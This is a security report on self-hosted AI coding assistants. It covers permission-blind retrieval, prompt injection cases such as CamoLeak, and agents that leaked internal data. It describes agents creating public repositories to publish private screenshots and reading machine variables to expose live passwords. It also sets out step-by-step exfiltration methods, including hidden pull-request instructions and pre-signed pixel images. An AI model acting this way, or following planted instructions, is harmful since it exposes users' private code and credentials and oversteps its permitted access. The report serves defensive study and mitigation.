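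A proxy or gateway can itself become a target, especially if it stores keys for several model providers. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on LiteLLM, a popular gateway, in which intruders stole credentials and mined cryptocurrency. The gateway therefore needs updates as promptly as the server behind it.

A server that only one developer uses should keep Ollama's default setting. With Docker, the administrator has to explicitly restrict the published port to the local machine. Even then, Docker versions before 28.0.0 may let other machines on the same network segment connect. A shared server should be on a private network or behind a VPN, and only the machines that need it should be able to connect. Cornelißen recommends testing from a different network, such as a phone's hotspot, and checking IPv6 addresses and forgotten test servers.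 A server that does not answer at one address may still be reachable at another.

Limits on outgoing traffic would have stopped the last step of Cyera's attack. The server would still have copied its memory into a new model, but it could not have sent that model to the attacker. The fix Cyera describes concerns only the size check, so restricting uploads is worthwhile even on an updated server. Otherwise an intruder might use the same function to send out the company's fine-tuned weights. An inference server rarely needs to contact anything except the registry it downloads models from, so the list of permitted destinations can be short. A team that runs only local models can also turn off Ollama's cloud features. Rapid7 found at least one cloud model listed on 79% of open servers, and if the owner had signed in, strangers could have used the owner's account.

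Developers' machines need a similar limit. Security Arsenal recommends that companies keep a list of approved model servers and enforce it at their outgoing proxy. It also suggests planting canary credentials in repositories. These can reveal that a session has leaked, but not necessarily through which server.

If a vulnerable server was reachable from the internet, Cyera advises the company to assume that its secrets have leaked and to replace them. These include the keys in environment variables and any that appeared in prompts or tool output. Those in prompts and tool output are harder to list, because nobody may know which files an agent opened. Saved agent sessions can help identify them, so the company should search the sessions before deleting them.

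If there are unfamiliar models on the server, Cornelißen advises disconnecting it and saving the model list, the logs and if possible the disk before deleting anything. The team should then replace the credentials from a clean machine, revoke the server's key in its Ollama account and rebuild the server, since removing the unfamiliar models is not enough. In the European Union, a company that has to report a personal data breach generally must do so within 72 hours of learning of it.

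## Assistants that answer from files the user may not open

A login keeps strangers out of an in-house assistant, but it doesn't limit what each employee can learn from it. A junior developer can usually open only some repositories. The assistant bypasses these restrictions if it searches a single index of all repositories for every user, or if the company fine-tuned its model on all of them. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy risks in retrieval systems, names exposure to unauthorised employees as one of the two main ways such systems leak documents.

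### How permissions get lost

A repository server checks permissions each time somebody opens a file. But to build a retrieval index, a program has to read all the files in advance, and the easiest way to set this up is to give it one account that can open everything. Unless the program also copies the list of who may read each file, the index won't record those permissions. Arceo and Narsing (2026) point out in *Securing the Agent* that search ranks passages by relevance, regardless of who has permission to read them.

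Fine-tuning discards file permissions more thoroughly. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes an employee, Bob, who has no access to the personnel department's files. If the company fine-tunes a model on those files and gives it to Bob, he can learn the pay policies by asking, or come across them in ordinary work. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) likewise warns that access controls can break down completely when one model fine-tuned on separately protected data serves everyone.

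### One question from a stolen account

Suppose an intruder has stolen the login of a junior developer on the web team, who cannot open the payments team's repository. The intruder asks the assistant how the payment service authenticates its callers.

1. The assistant checks the login, which is valid.
2. It searches the index. The closest matches are the payment service's login code, a design document and an open ticket about tokens that expire too late.
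3. It puts these passages into the model's context.
4. The model explains which service issues the tokens and how the payment service checks them, and mentions that old tokens work for longer than they should.

The indexing account read the files in the payments repository earlier, with full permission. The junior developer's account never tried to open that repository, so the repository server has no refused request to report.

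If the company had fine-tuned the model on the payments code, the intruder could get an answer without any search, though it would be less reliable. If the search checked permissions and the weights held no restricted code, the assistant could use only the files the junior developer may open. The intruder would still have access to all of those files through the assistant, because permission checks don't detect a stolen account.

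### Checking permissions during the search

Arceo and Narsing, who work at Red Hat, built such checks into OGX, an open-source framework that companies can run themselves. The search may return only this set of documents:

{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

Here q is the question, u is the user, D is the whole document collection and θ is the minimum relevance. P is the company's access policy, which specifies which documents each user may open.

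They tested it on three invented departments with 100 documents each. Users asked 300 questions about other departments' documents. Without the checks, 98–100% of these questions returned at least one forbidden passage, partly because every question was aimed at forbidden material. In another 90 questions, the researchers tried to manipulate the assistant with injected instructions, and 62–80% of these retrieved forbidden passages without the checks. With the checks, no question in either set did. The main tests used a proprietary OpenAI model, but both the leak and the remedy were in the search, so the result should also hold for open models.

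The checks added about 19 milliseconds to a search, most of it spent contacting the login server. A small self-hosted model took about 450 milliseconds to answer, so users would hardly notice the extra delay. Moving the agent's tool calls from the user's machine to the server added more time, about three seconds per request. Arceo and Narsing recommend the move because an altered program on the user's machine could otherwise call a search that has no checks. A team that keeps its coding agents on laptops should at least make sure that the index can't be searched without the checks.

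Whether the permission check comes before or after ranking also matters. Some databases can apply permissions during the search. Others fetch the best matches first, and the software then discards the forbidden ones. When Arceo and Narsing tested this second method, the share of relevant passages found fell from 100% in a collection of 100 passages to 0.2% in one of 50,000, because other departments' passages had filled the list of candidates. A team whose assistant finds so little may be tempted to switch the check off. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), by contrast, checking permissions before ranking did not reduce the share of permitted items found. Searches without checks put forbidden items into 82% of 100,000 contexts.

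The survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) cites a much worse result for fetching first, which exposed unauthorised material in 86.1% of queries. Arceo and Narsing's version exposed none, so the survey's figure may include passages that the software fetched and then discarded. Either way, enforcing permissions in the database makes mistakes less likely. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated typical bugs in filters written by application developers, and 0.2% of 1,000 queries leaked data, while none did when the database itself restricted the rows.

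All these checks rely on correct labels. *Context Kubernetes* (2026) reports a prototype in which the software that feeds files to the index was missing one field in its configuration. As a result, 38 of 47 test queries returned material from outside the user's role, including personnel policies sent to sales staff, even though every permission check passed. The paper recommends taking labels from the system that owns the files and testing the whole chain. A software team could plant a canary in a restricted repository, log in as a junior developer and ask the assistant about it.

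The index files need their own protection, even if they don't store the text. They represent each passage's meaning as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and attackers can recover approximate text from these vectors, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

### Why other readers of the answer matter

Microsoft says that Microsoft 365 Copilot retrieves only content that the current user is allowed to open. Bhatt and colleagues argue that this check is too weak when somebody else will read the result. In their example, Bob emails Alice to ask for a meeting date, and the email contains hidden instructions for her assistant to look up a project's revenue in millions and suggest that day of the month. Alice is allowed to open the revenue file, so the permission check passes. The assistant drafts a reply suggesting 7 May. Alice reads it, sees nothing wrong and sends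 it, and Bob learns that the revenue is $7 million.

They therefore propose that an assistant may use a document only if every participant in the interaction may open it. Under this rule, the assistant would have to leave out the revenue file or ask Alice for consent. In a software team, the participants would include everyone who can read what the assistant writes, so an assistant that comments on a public repository should draw only on public material.

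Bhatt and colleagues support the rule with worked scenarios and logical argument. They did not measure how often the email attack succeeds or how much the rule reduces an assistant's usefulness. The loss could be large, because people often write to colleagues to tell them something they can't look up. Asking for consent each time would preserve that use, but users may soon approve the requests without reading them.

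### Fine-tuning for people with the same access

When a search returns a passage, the software can look up which file it came from and who may open that file. An answer from a fine-tuned model has no such record, because training blends all the files into the same weights. Bhatt and colleagues note that a filter on the answers therefore can't determine whether a statement came from data the user may not see. They also consider differential privacy a poor fit for information spread over many related files, such as the design of a payment service.

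Their solution is to restrict who may use the model. A person may use a fine-tuned model only if they may open every document in its training data. If a company trains on everything, hardly anyone may qualify, so it has to choose the documents and the users together. Finding the best combination is computationally hard in general, and Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut:

1. For each distinct access list, collect all the documents that everyone on the list may open.
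2. Add any other group that may open all of those documents.
3. Multiply the number of groups by the number of documents, and choose the combination with the largest product.

For example, suppose the web, platform and payments teams share 600 files, web and platform share another 400, and payments alone has 200 more. The method multiplies the number of teams that could use a model by the number of files it could train on. This gives 3 × 600 = 1,800 for a model for all three teams, 2 × 1,000 = 2,000 for one for web and platform, and 1 × 800 = 800 for one for payments. The method would choose the model for web and platform because its result is highest. An intruder with the junior web developer's account could then learn nothing from the payments team's 200 files, but the payments team could not use the model.

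The guarantee follows from the rule, since every user could already open every file the model learned from. It still depends on correct access lists, and Bhatt and colleagues didn't test for leaks or measure the quality of the resulting models. Microsoft has built a version of the rule into Copilot Tuning, its service for fine-tuning models on a company's documents. Microsoft says the service leaves out files that the model's intended user groups can't open. Teams that fine-tune in-house would have to build this step themselves.

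Permissions also change after training. A Microsoft notice reposted in itelio's *(Updated) Microsoft 365 Copilot* says that the training snapshots do not update when the underlying files change, so customers have to retrain. An in-house model also has to be retrained if the platform team closes a repository to the web team.

### Separate models, adapters or retrieval alone

A company that wants to fine-tune on restricted code can train a separate model for each access group. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) tested a setup in which three departments each had their own model and documents, and no attack prompt obtained another department's data. This approach is expensive because the company must train and run a model for every group.

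Adapters reduce that cost. An adapter is the small set of additional weights that LoRA trains, and several adapters can share one base model. *AdapterSwap* (2024) trained one for each category of data and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Llama 2's perplexity on the restricted text was 2.4 with access to the right adapter and 15.2 without it. *AC-LoRA* chooses adapters based on both the user's permissions and the question. *Secure LLM inference*, by Venkatesh, Penumalla and colleagues, describes a similar design at IBM for uses that include code assistance.

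Adapters protect restricted code only if the company sorts the training data correctly. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) acknowledges that its system controls which adapter is used but not what that adapter has learned. An adapter trained on both web and payments code would leak payments code to the web team, no matter how carefully the software chose the adapter. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that role-specific adapters take more resources to run and maintain as the number of roles grows.

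| Option | What protects restricted code | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on files open to all its users | The code is not in the weights | The model learns nothing about restricted projects |
| One model per access group | Each group can reach only its own model | Training and hardware for every group |
| One adapter per access group | Software selects adapters by permission | More adapters to maintain, and mistakes in sorting the data |
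| Unmodified base model with retrieval | A permission check at every search | The model has no learned knowledge of the codebase |

Most software teams are safer using retrieval for restricted repositories and fine-tuning only on code that every user of the assistant may open. A new permission then takes effect as soon as it reaches the index, without retraining. The team gives up some quality, since fine-tuning can help a lot on private code, and Bhatt and colleagues see retrieval more as a complement to fine-tuning than as a replacement.

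### Telling the model to keep a secret

A simpler approach would be to give the model everything and list in the system prompt what it must not reveal. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) tested such instructions by putting a random number into the context of eight proprietary models and telling them never to reveal or hint at it. The models refused all 160 direct requests. The researchers then gave them unrelated tasks, such as listing random numbers, and trained a small model, the decoder, to guess the secret number from the answers.

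With two-digit secrets, the decoder recovered every test number from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, it recovered 82% from Claude and 44% from Gemini, where a random guess would be right once in 10,000. With eight digits, it guessed at best 41% of the individual digits correctly, against 10% by chance. Two of the eight models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, leaked nothing measurable at four digits or more.

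The likely cause is that the models avoid the number they are protecting. If a model lists hundreds of two-digit numbers and 47 almost never appears, its absence reveals the secret. Other numbers in the same context did not leak. Stricter instructions can therefore increase the leakage. For Claude, the decoder guessed 64% of digits correctly under a long, formal confidentiality policy and only 5% under a one-line request. Gemini leaked heavily regardless of the wording.

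This behaviour comes from the models, so in-house deployments probably share it. The researchers also tested the open model OLMo-3-32B-Think. For the fully trained version, the decoder reduced the uncertainty about a random two-digit number from about 6.64 bits (log₂ 100) to 1.37 bits. Training a decoder for two-digit secrets cost about $134 in queries to Claude, and the four-digit attack cost about $5,000. With an open model, an attacker could practise the attack on their own copy.

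But these figures are for the most revealing prompts, and requests for ordinary prose leaked almost nothing about the numbers. The attacker must also know the secret's length, and the operator must have singled out the value for protection. Fairoze and colleagues did not try to recover passwords or other free text. Their closest test was whether a decoder could tell if a particular personal fact had been in Claude's context when it wrote routine messages. The decoder detected 64% of the facts that were present, but wrongly reported 32% of the absent ones as present. These results do not show that an attacker could reconstruct a login design from unrelated answers.

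An attacker who can inject instructions does not need such a decoder. In a test with a personal assistant, Claude refused direct requests for a nine-digit social security number, but wrote it out in 69 of 70 trials when given an injected request for it in disguised form.

Separate filters are no more reliable. *Secure Multifaceted-RAG for Enterprise* (2025) trained a small model to recognise questions about confidential projects before they went to an outside service. The model caught 99% of these questions when all of them named the project, but only 74% when the test included some that did not. An intruder could therefore get more questions past the filter by leaving out the name.

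A company cannot yet leave access decisions to the agent either. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) gave agents broad access to simulated business systems and 100 requests, each in an authorised and an unauthorised version. An agent passed only if it completed the authorised version and did no harm in the unauthorised one. The best of 11 model configurations, GPT 6.2 Astra, passed 59.8%. In 78.3% of violations in the unauthorised versions, the agent read a protected record before checking whether the requester was entitled to it. Gemini 4 Neon did this in about a third of the unauthorised versions, though it then refused the forbidden action every time.

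On a separate set of tasks with protected records, a short checklist of what to verify raised the success rate of all four models tested to 97–100%. But somebody has to write the checklist, and the tasks involved payments and customer records, not source code. Zhao and Lin treat the agent's judgement as an extra layer on top of technical enforcement. If an agent reads the payments team's login code before deciding to refuse, the code is already in its context, and probably in the saved session too.

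## Hidden instructions in a pull request: the GitHub Copilot Chat flaw

A stranger can use an assistant to steal files that its user may open, even if permission checks stop the assistant from showing users files they may not open. In June 2025, Omer Mayraz of the security company Legit Security found a way to do this with GitHub Copilot Chat, the assistant built into the code-hosting site GitHub. He hid instructions in a pull request (a proposed change to a repository), and the assistant sent text from a private repository to his server. He published the flaw in October 2025 under the name CamoLeak.

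The method is a form of prompt injection. It works because the system prompt, the developer's question and the file under discussion all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributes the weakness to the fact that models cannot reliably tell instructions from data. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types to the model, whereas CamoLeak was indirect because Mayraz left his text for somebody else's assistant to read.

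### How CamoLeak worked

GitHub lets users add comments to a pull request description that the web page does not display. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how Mayraz put instructions in such a comment. The repository's owner got the usual notification, which did not show the hidden text, but Copilot Chat received it. When a different user opened the pull request and asked Copilot to explain it, the assistant followed Mayraz's instructions.

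Copilot Chat works with the permissions of whoever is asking, so it can read that person's private repositories. The request to fetch the files came from the attacker's text, but Copilot carried it out in the user's session. A permission check would not have flagged the request, because the user was allowed to see the files.

The attacker still needed to get the data out. In an early version of the attack, Copilot put the private text into a link, and the data left only if the user clicked it. An image needs no click because the browser requests it automatically, and the image's address can carry information.

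GitHub guards against this by blocking images from outside domains unless they pass through Camo, its image proxy, which fetches only addresses that GitHub has signed in advance. Copilot could not sign a new address containing stolen text, so Mayraz had GitHub sign a set of addresses beforehand, one for each letter and symbol. His hidden instructions then made Copilot display the images in the order that spelled out the private text. Each image was a single transparent pixel, so the user saw nothing unusual, but Mayraz could read the text from the order of the requests to his server.

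In this way, Mayraz recovered the description of an undisclosed vulnerability from an issue in a private project. He also had Copilot search the user's code for Amazon cloud keys and send him the result. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* reports both kinds of leak. The team can revoke a leaked key, but the description stays useful to an attacker until the team has fixed the vulnerability.

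Legit Security rates the flaw 9.6 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale. OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) classes it as an incident with realised harm. However, Legit Security describes only Mayraz's own demonstration and reports no theft from other users.

Mayraz reported the flaw through HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports. According to Legit Security, GitHub said it had fixed the problem as of 14 August by turning off images in Copilot Chat altogether. The public learned of the flaw on 8 October, eight weeks later.

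In *GitHub Copilot Chat*, Willison describes an earlier image leak in the assistant's version for the VS Code editor. GitHub closed it with a narrower fix, blocking only images from untrusted domains. That rule would not have stopped CamoLeak, because its images came from GitHub's own domain. Turning off images is more dependable, but the model can still follow hidden text. Mayraz had also made Copilot recommend a malicious package to another user, an attack that needs no images.

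### The same pattern in GitLab Duo

Mayraz had already found a similar flaw in GitLab Duo, a rival code-hosting site's assistant that ran on Anthropic's Claude. Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* appeared on 22 May 2025, after a private report to GitLab on 12 February. Duo followed instructions hidden in descriptions, comments, commit messages, issues and source code. In the demonstration, a user asked Duo an ordinary question about a file in a public project, and the answer included an image URL containing code changes from a private project.

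GitLab's patch stops Duo from displaying images and forms that point outside gitlab.com. This resembles GitHub's earlier rule about trusted domains, so it protects users only as long as no address under gitlab.com passes data on to outsiders.

Both products used hosted models that followed the planted text, but the data leaked because of how the surrounding software displayed the answer. An in-house chat interface that displays images from any address would have the same weakness, whichever model it used.

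### Three conditions for theft

In his note on the Duo case, also titled *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*, Willison identifies three conditions that combine in such attacks. The assistant can reach private information, it reads text in which untrusted outsiders can plant instructions, and it has a way to send data out. Completely removing any one of these conditions prevents this kind of theft, but also takes away something developers use.

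A team can remove the agent's access to private material by having it review outside contributions in a session that can open only the public repository. The agent then can't check a proposed change against internal design documents or find the private services that the change would break, so a developer has to do both.

Keeping out strangers' text is harder. The public can't file issues in a private repository, but its developers still use outside libraries and their documentation, look things up on the web and copy customers' bug reports into tickets. An agent that couldn't read any of this would be of little use for fixing a bug in a library. A team can filter out hidden comments, but visible text can also contain instructions.

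Turning off images closes only one route for stolen data. An agent with a shell can send data to any server the machine can reach, and an agent that comments on public pull requests can publish data in a comment. If the team blocks outgoing traffic, the agent can no longer install packages or read online documentation unless the team sets up internal copies or a list of approved sites. Blocking traffic also addresses only theft, so a manipulated agent could still add a backdoor to the code or approve a bad change.

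### Attacks that researchers found on GitHub

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 142.7 million public issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI agents. They found 43 attacks, about one in every 3.3 million items. Nineteen tried to steal secrets such as access tokens. More than half targeted an agent that the project itself ran, for example to sort new issues. Nine named that agent's real tools or output fields, so the attackers had studied the project's setup. Only four attacks were in pull requests, and the rest were in issues.

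These numbers are a lower bound, since the search left out visible instructions, source code and commit messages. The attacks also last a long time. On 10 November 2026, 34 were still there, some in issues that the maintainers had closed. An agent that reads old issues for background can still find them.

Nakibly and Babo tested each of the 43 attacks on five proprietary models with simulated tools. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest, carried out eight, and the other four carried out none. No attack succeeded once the researchers removed the hidden comments. Each model had one try at each attack, and the system prompts only approximated the real ones, so the results are weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed in practice.

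Removing all hidden comments would also delete messages that projects write to coordinate their own agents. These made up 1,519 of the 2,281 hidden texts for AI agents that the researchers confirmed. Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend filtering by author, which removes hidden comments from outsiders but keeps those from the project's own members and programs.

### An open model behind an open-source agent

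All three conditions can still occur together when a team runs an open model behind an open-source agent such as OpenCode. The agent reads private code and outside documentation, and its shell can send data out more directly than a row of invisible images can. The team also has to find and fix such flaws itself, whereas GitHub could turn off images for every Copilot Chat user at once. However, the team decides which repositories the agent can open and which servers its machine can reach.

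Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026) tested almost exactly this arrangement in *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*. They ran gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, in OpenCode on 100 public repositories and let the agent act without asking permission. In each session, they prompted the agent to explain the codebase, while an instruction planted in the README file told it to run a harmless script.

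The researchers calculated the attack success rate (ASR) as R × C, where R is the share of sessions in which the agent opened the README and C is the share of those in which it then ran the script. In the repositories with the simplest structure, R was 92.1% and C was 47.6%, so the attack succeeded in about 44% of sessions. In the most modular repositories, it succeeded in 26.5%. The agent opened the README almost as often there, but ran the script less often after opening it.

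The rates depend heavily on details of the test. In one experiment on a subset of ten repositories, the planted instruction succeeded in 25.7% of sessions. In another on the same subset, the model obeyed a plain instruction near the top of the README only 8% of the times it opened the file. The study covers only one model, and getting a model to run a local script is easier for an attacker than getting it to send out private code.

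An attack's success depends on the agent software as well as the model. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 in both OpenCode and OpenAI's own agent, Codex, and attacks succeeded more often in Codex. A team therefore can't assume that a model's score in one agent holds in another.

### How current open models compare

*On Task, Off Track* (2026) gives injection rates for three more recent open models, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3. It uses two existing sets of simulated tasks for agents with tools, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. Some attacks have a fixed goal chosen by the attacker. Others, called near-target attacks, are meant to produce an incorrect or harmful result that is close to what the user asked for. When the goal is a particular tool call, an attack counts as successful only if the agent calls that tool with the key details the attacker wanted and did not do so in a run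 without the attack. The rates cover only cases in which the agent reached the planted text.

The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded within three attempts. Meta-SecAlign is an open model that Meta trained to resist prompt injection, and the last three models are proprietary.

| Model | AgentDojo, fixed goal | AgentDojo, near-target, harmful | AgentDojo, near-target, incorrect | AgentDyn, near-target, incorrect |
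|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 4.4 | 12.8 | 27.6 | 41.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9 | 8.3 | 32.2 | 43.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5 | 8.3 | 16.4 | 35.3 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 1.6 | 5.2 | 21.5 | 31.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3 | 5.7 | 32.4 | 32.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5 | 4.1 | 10.9 | 16.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 7.5 | 16.5 |

Every model looks fairly safe against attacks with fixed goals. The near-target attacks succeed much more often, probably because they give the agent fewer signs that something is wrong. The three ordinary open models produced harmful results more often than the proprietary ones, but GPT-5.6 Sol was as easy to lead to an incorrect result on AgentDojo as any open model. The figures are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often someone could steal a company's code.

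Small, older models are far more vulnerable to injected instructions. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models with instructions planted in documents. The attacks succeeded 89.7% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B and 85.5% on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 10.7% on Claude Sonnet 5. A team that chooses a small model to save on hardware may lose much of its resistance to injection.

Attackers who can revise their text also succeed more often than a fixed benchmark suggests. *IterInject* (2026) reports success in 237 of 248 cases on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 86 of 248 on GLM-5.1. In *Agent Against Agent* (2026), attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded in 93.3% of AgentDojo cases within ten tries. If the model is open, attackers can test and revise their text on their own copy.

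### Training the model to resist

Training can greatly reduce the success rate. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to cause a harmful action and usually keep it out of the agent's final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates differed widely even among models with similar scores on a science test, so the researchers think resistance depends more on the model family and its training than on general ability.

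No model resisted every attack. Even a 0.5% success rate means about one success in 200 attempts, although the participants could see the whole conversation before they wrote their text, which a real attacker usually can't. Dziemian and colleagues found the open models generally less robust, including an earlier, 70-billion-parameter version of SecAlign. The table above also shows that Meta-SecAlign did well against fixed goals but gave an incorrect result in about a fifth of the near-target attacks on AgentDojo.

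Models can't simply learn to ignore every instruction in a repository. Jha and colleagues point out that documentation legitimately contains instructions, such as the commands for installing a package. The model has to infer which ones serve the user, and it will sometimes be wrong.

Written warnings have the same limitation, though they are easy to add. When Day and colleagues added a policy against running scripts found in repository files, the attack success rate fell from 25.7% to 10.2%. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with shell access on 40 longer tasks. On a subset where attacks often succeeded, stricter instructions in the prompt cut the rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, while separate models that screen for harmful content left it at about 44%. The stricter instructions also made some models worse at their ordinary tasks.

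### Limiting what the agent can reach

Access limits work even when injected instructions fool the model, as Arceo and Narsing's permission checks did. CamoLeak shows that limits based on the user's permissions aren't enough, because the user had permission to open the stolen files. Access has to be limited to what the task requires, and an agent that summarises a stranger's pull request rarely needs the user's other repositories.

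Restricting an agent to certain tools gives limited protection. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) presents 90 cases in which an attacker tries to change the outcome of a task the agent is already doing. In one of its three simulated settings, the agent maintains an open-source repository and the attackers are outside contributors. Across five models, three of them open, attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time without a defence and 15.4% with a policy on tool use. The policy did not block most attacks because they used tools the task required and changed only details such as an amount or the text of a message. Similarly, a rule that lets an agent post comments does not control whether a comment contains private code.

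Tools that detect and remove injected text cut the success rate of attacks that stated the attacker's goal outright to 2.4%, but attacks that made false claims about the current situation still succeeded 12.1% of the time. A sentence claiming that a contributor already has approval, for example, contains no order for a detector to find.

An agent can't send out a file it can't open, whatever the model or the wording of the attack. The case for limiting access to data and networks rests more on how theft works than on measurements from real codebases. Jha and colleagues note that researchers have tested isolation mainly on general tasks and seldom on repositories, where instructions and data are mixed.

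For agents that read public issues, Nakibly and Babo recommend withholding secrets, write access and a shell unless the task needs them. They also advise against relying on a model's verdict alone to pass a security gate, because an attacker may have influenced the verdict. Day and colleagues suggest asking the developer to approve each shell command and file change, though this interrupts the work.

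A team can avoid most of these interruptions by using two agents. One reads outsiders' text and has no access to private code or credentials. The other works on private code and can't contact the internet. Developers then have to copy information between the two, and an outsider's bug report pasted into the private session can contain hidden instructions, so the block on outgoing traffic has to stay in place even when everything in that session seems to come from colleagues.

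## Internal images and passwords that coding agents put on GitHub

Coding agents have also exposed company information without any hostile text in their context. In September 2026, the security company Glow reported that agents had posted thousands of internal screenshots in public GitHub repositories. In November, another security company, Apiiro, reported that public copies of a settings file written by Claude Code contained passwords. Another report that month described an agent that couldn't find a configuration file, read the machine's variables instead and exposed live passwords.

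Glow and Apiiro both sell security products, so they benefit when such leaks look common. Other evidence confirms how both leaks happened, but the totals come from the companies themselves.

### Why agents made screenshots public

Developers who change a screen usually show reviewers what it looked like before and after. On GitHub's website, they can drag the images into the pull request. Agents mostly work through gh, GitHub's command-line program, which could add only text until September. According to The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub* (2026), developers had been asking GitHub to change this since 2020. Images stored in the private repository appeared broken to reviewers in the pull request.

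The agents solved this by creating a second, public repository, putting the screenshots there and linking to them from the private pull request. Reviewers saw the images they expected and had no reason to ask where the files were stored.

Glow's *PixelLeak* describes a lab test of this behaviour using Claude Code with the Opus 5 model. The agent had to change the colour of a header in a Minesweeper game and show reviewers the result, while keeping everything except one web page out of the private repository. It concluded that it had to host the images elsewhere and created a public repository for them. It could instead have saved the images on the developer's machine and asked the developer to attach them in a browser. A single test doesn't show how often agents create public repositories for images.

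At one software vendor, agents working for several engineers began using the workaround in early July, posting screenshots publicly. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill, a file of instructions that an agent loads and follows, to use on every ticket. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and screen recordings, along with written summaries of features still weeks or months from release.

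### What the images showed and whose they were

Glow counted more than 13,000 images from developers at over 300 organisations. At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent checking a fix to an internal billing screen published a utility company's billing records. At a financial services firm, the images showed a withdrawal screen for a named client and the internal treasury console that the firm uses to move money. Two recordings showed a walkthrough of that console.

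Such recordings show an attacker parts of the system's design that are hard to work out from code alone, such as which steps a payment goes through and what staff see at each one. Deleting the recordings does not remove this knowledge from anyone who has already seen them.

Glow has not published how it found the images or how it worked out which organisation they belonged to. Matching them to an organisation is difficult because in 93% of cases the images were in a repository under an employee's own username. A company can check the accounts of everyone who commits to its private repositories, as Glow advises, but outsiders can't see who those people are and would have to rely on public profiles or what the images show. The number of organisations is therefore less certain than the explanation of how the leak happened.

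Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, reports that The Hacker News independently checked part of Glow's findings. The news site counted roughly 130 public repositories created by gitshot, a small open-source tool for sharing screenshots in code reviews, and confirmed from the tool's code that uploads are public unless the user changes the setting. This fits Glow's count of over 100 public accounts that leaked work through gitshot. About a third of the affected organisations had developers who used the tool, so the check does not cover the rest. Glow has not said whether anyone else downloaded the images.

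### Would an open model do the same?

Agents needed a workaround because of the missing feature in gh, but the model chose one that made the images public. It could do so only because the agent had permission to create public repositories. Where developers had set up gitshot themselves, its default setting made the images public. At several large organisations, however, the agent found gitshot by itself.

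An open model with the same tools and permissions would probably do the same. The agents in Glow's cases used several models, according to The Hacker News, though Glow hasn't named them. Running the model in-house doesn't prevent the leak, because the agent uploads the images from the developer's machine.

On 1 September, four weeks before Glow published its findings, GitHub released version 2.99.0 of gh, which can attach images directly to a pull request. GitHub says agents can use this feature, but Heaton points out that it doesn't work on GitHub Enterprise Server, the edition of GitHub that companies install on their own machines. Teams that host both their code and their model in-house may therefore still have the original problem. If a developer's machine is also logged in to a personal account on GitHub's public site, an agent could post the images there.

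Updating gh is not enough if agents still load a skill containing the old method. Heaton recommends reading the shared instruction files and removing gitshot unless the team has deliberately pointed it at a private location.

### How "don't ask again" saves a password

The leak that Apiiro found begins with a permission prompt. By default, Claude Code asks before it runs most shell commands. If the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule in .claude/settings.local.json in the project folder. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) explains that the rule is sometimes a general pattern and sometimes the exact command. An exact command is saved in plain text, including any password in it.

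The developer may not have typed the password. *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives an example in which a developer asks Claude Code to take a quick look at a test database. The agent finds the password in the project's configuration and puts it in the command, and the developer approves the command permanently.

The cause is the design of the agent software. Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with two recent models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. Of the 16 coding agents it compared, only Claude Code saved full commands to a project file by default. A team that connects Claude Code to an open model through Ollama should expect the same result. The model has some influence, because if it writes a command that refers to a variable instead of containing the password, the saved command includes only the variable's name.

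### Reconciling the counts

News reports give different totals for the secrets Apiiro found. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) describes 1,122 secrets in the local settings files and 1,160 elsewhere, which add up to 2,282. Other reports give a total of 2,539. The totals differ because 1,122 is the number of files that contained secrets. Those files held 1,379 different secrets, and 1,379 + 1,160 = 2,539.

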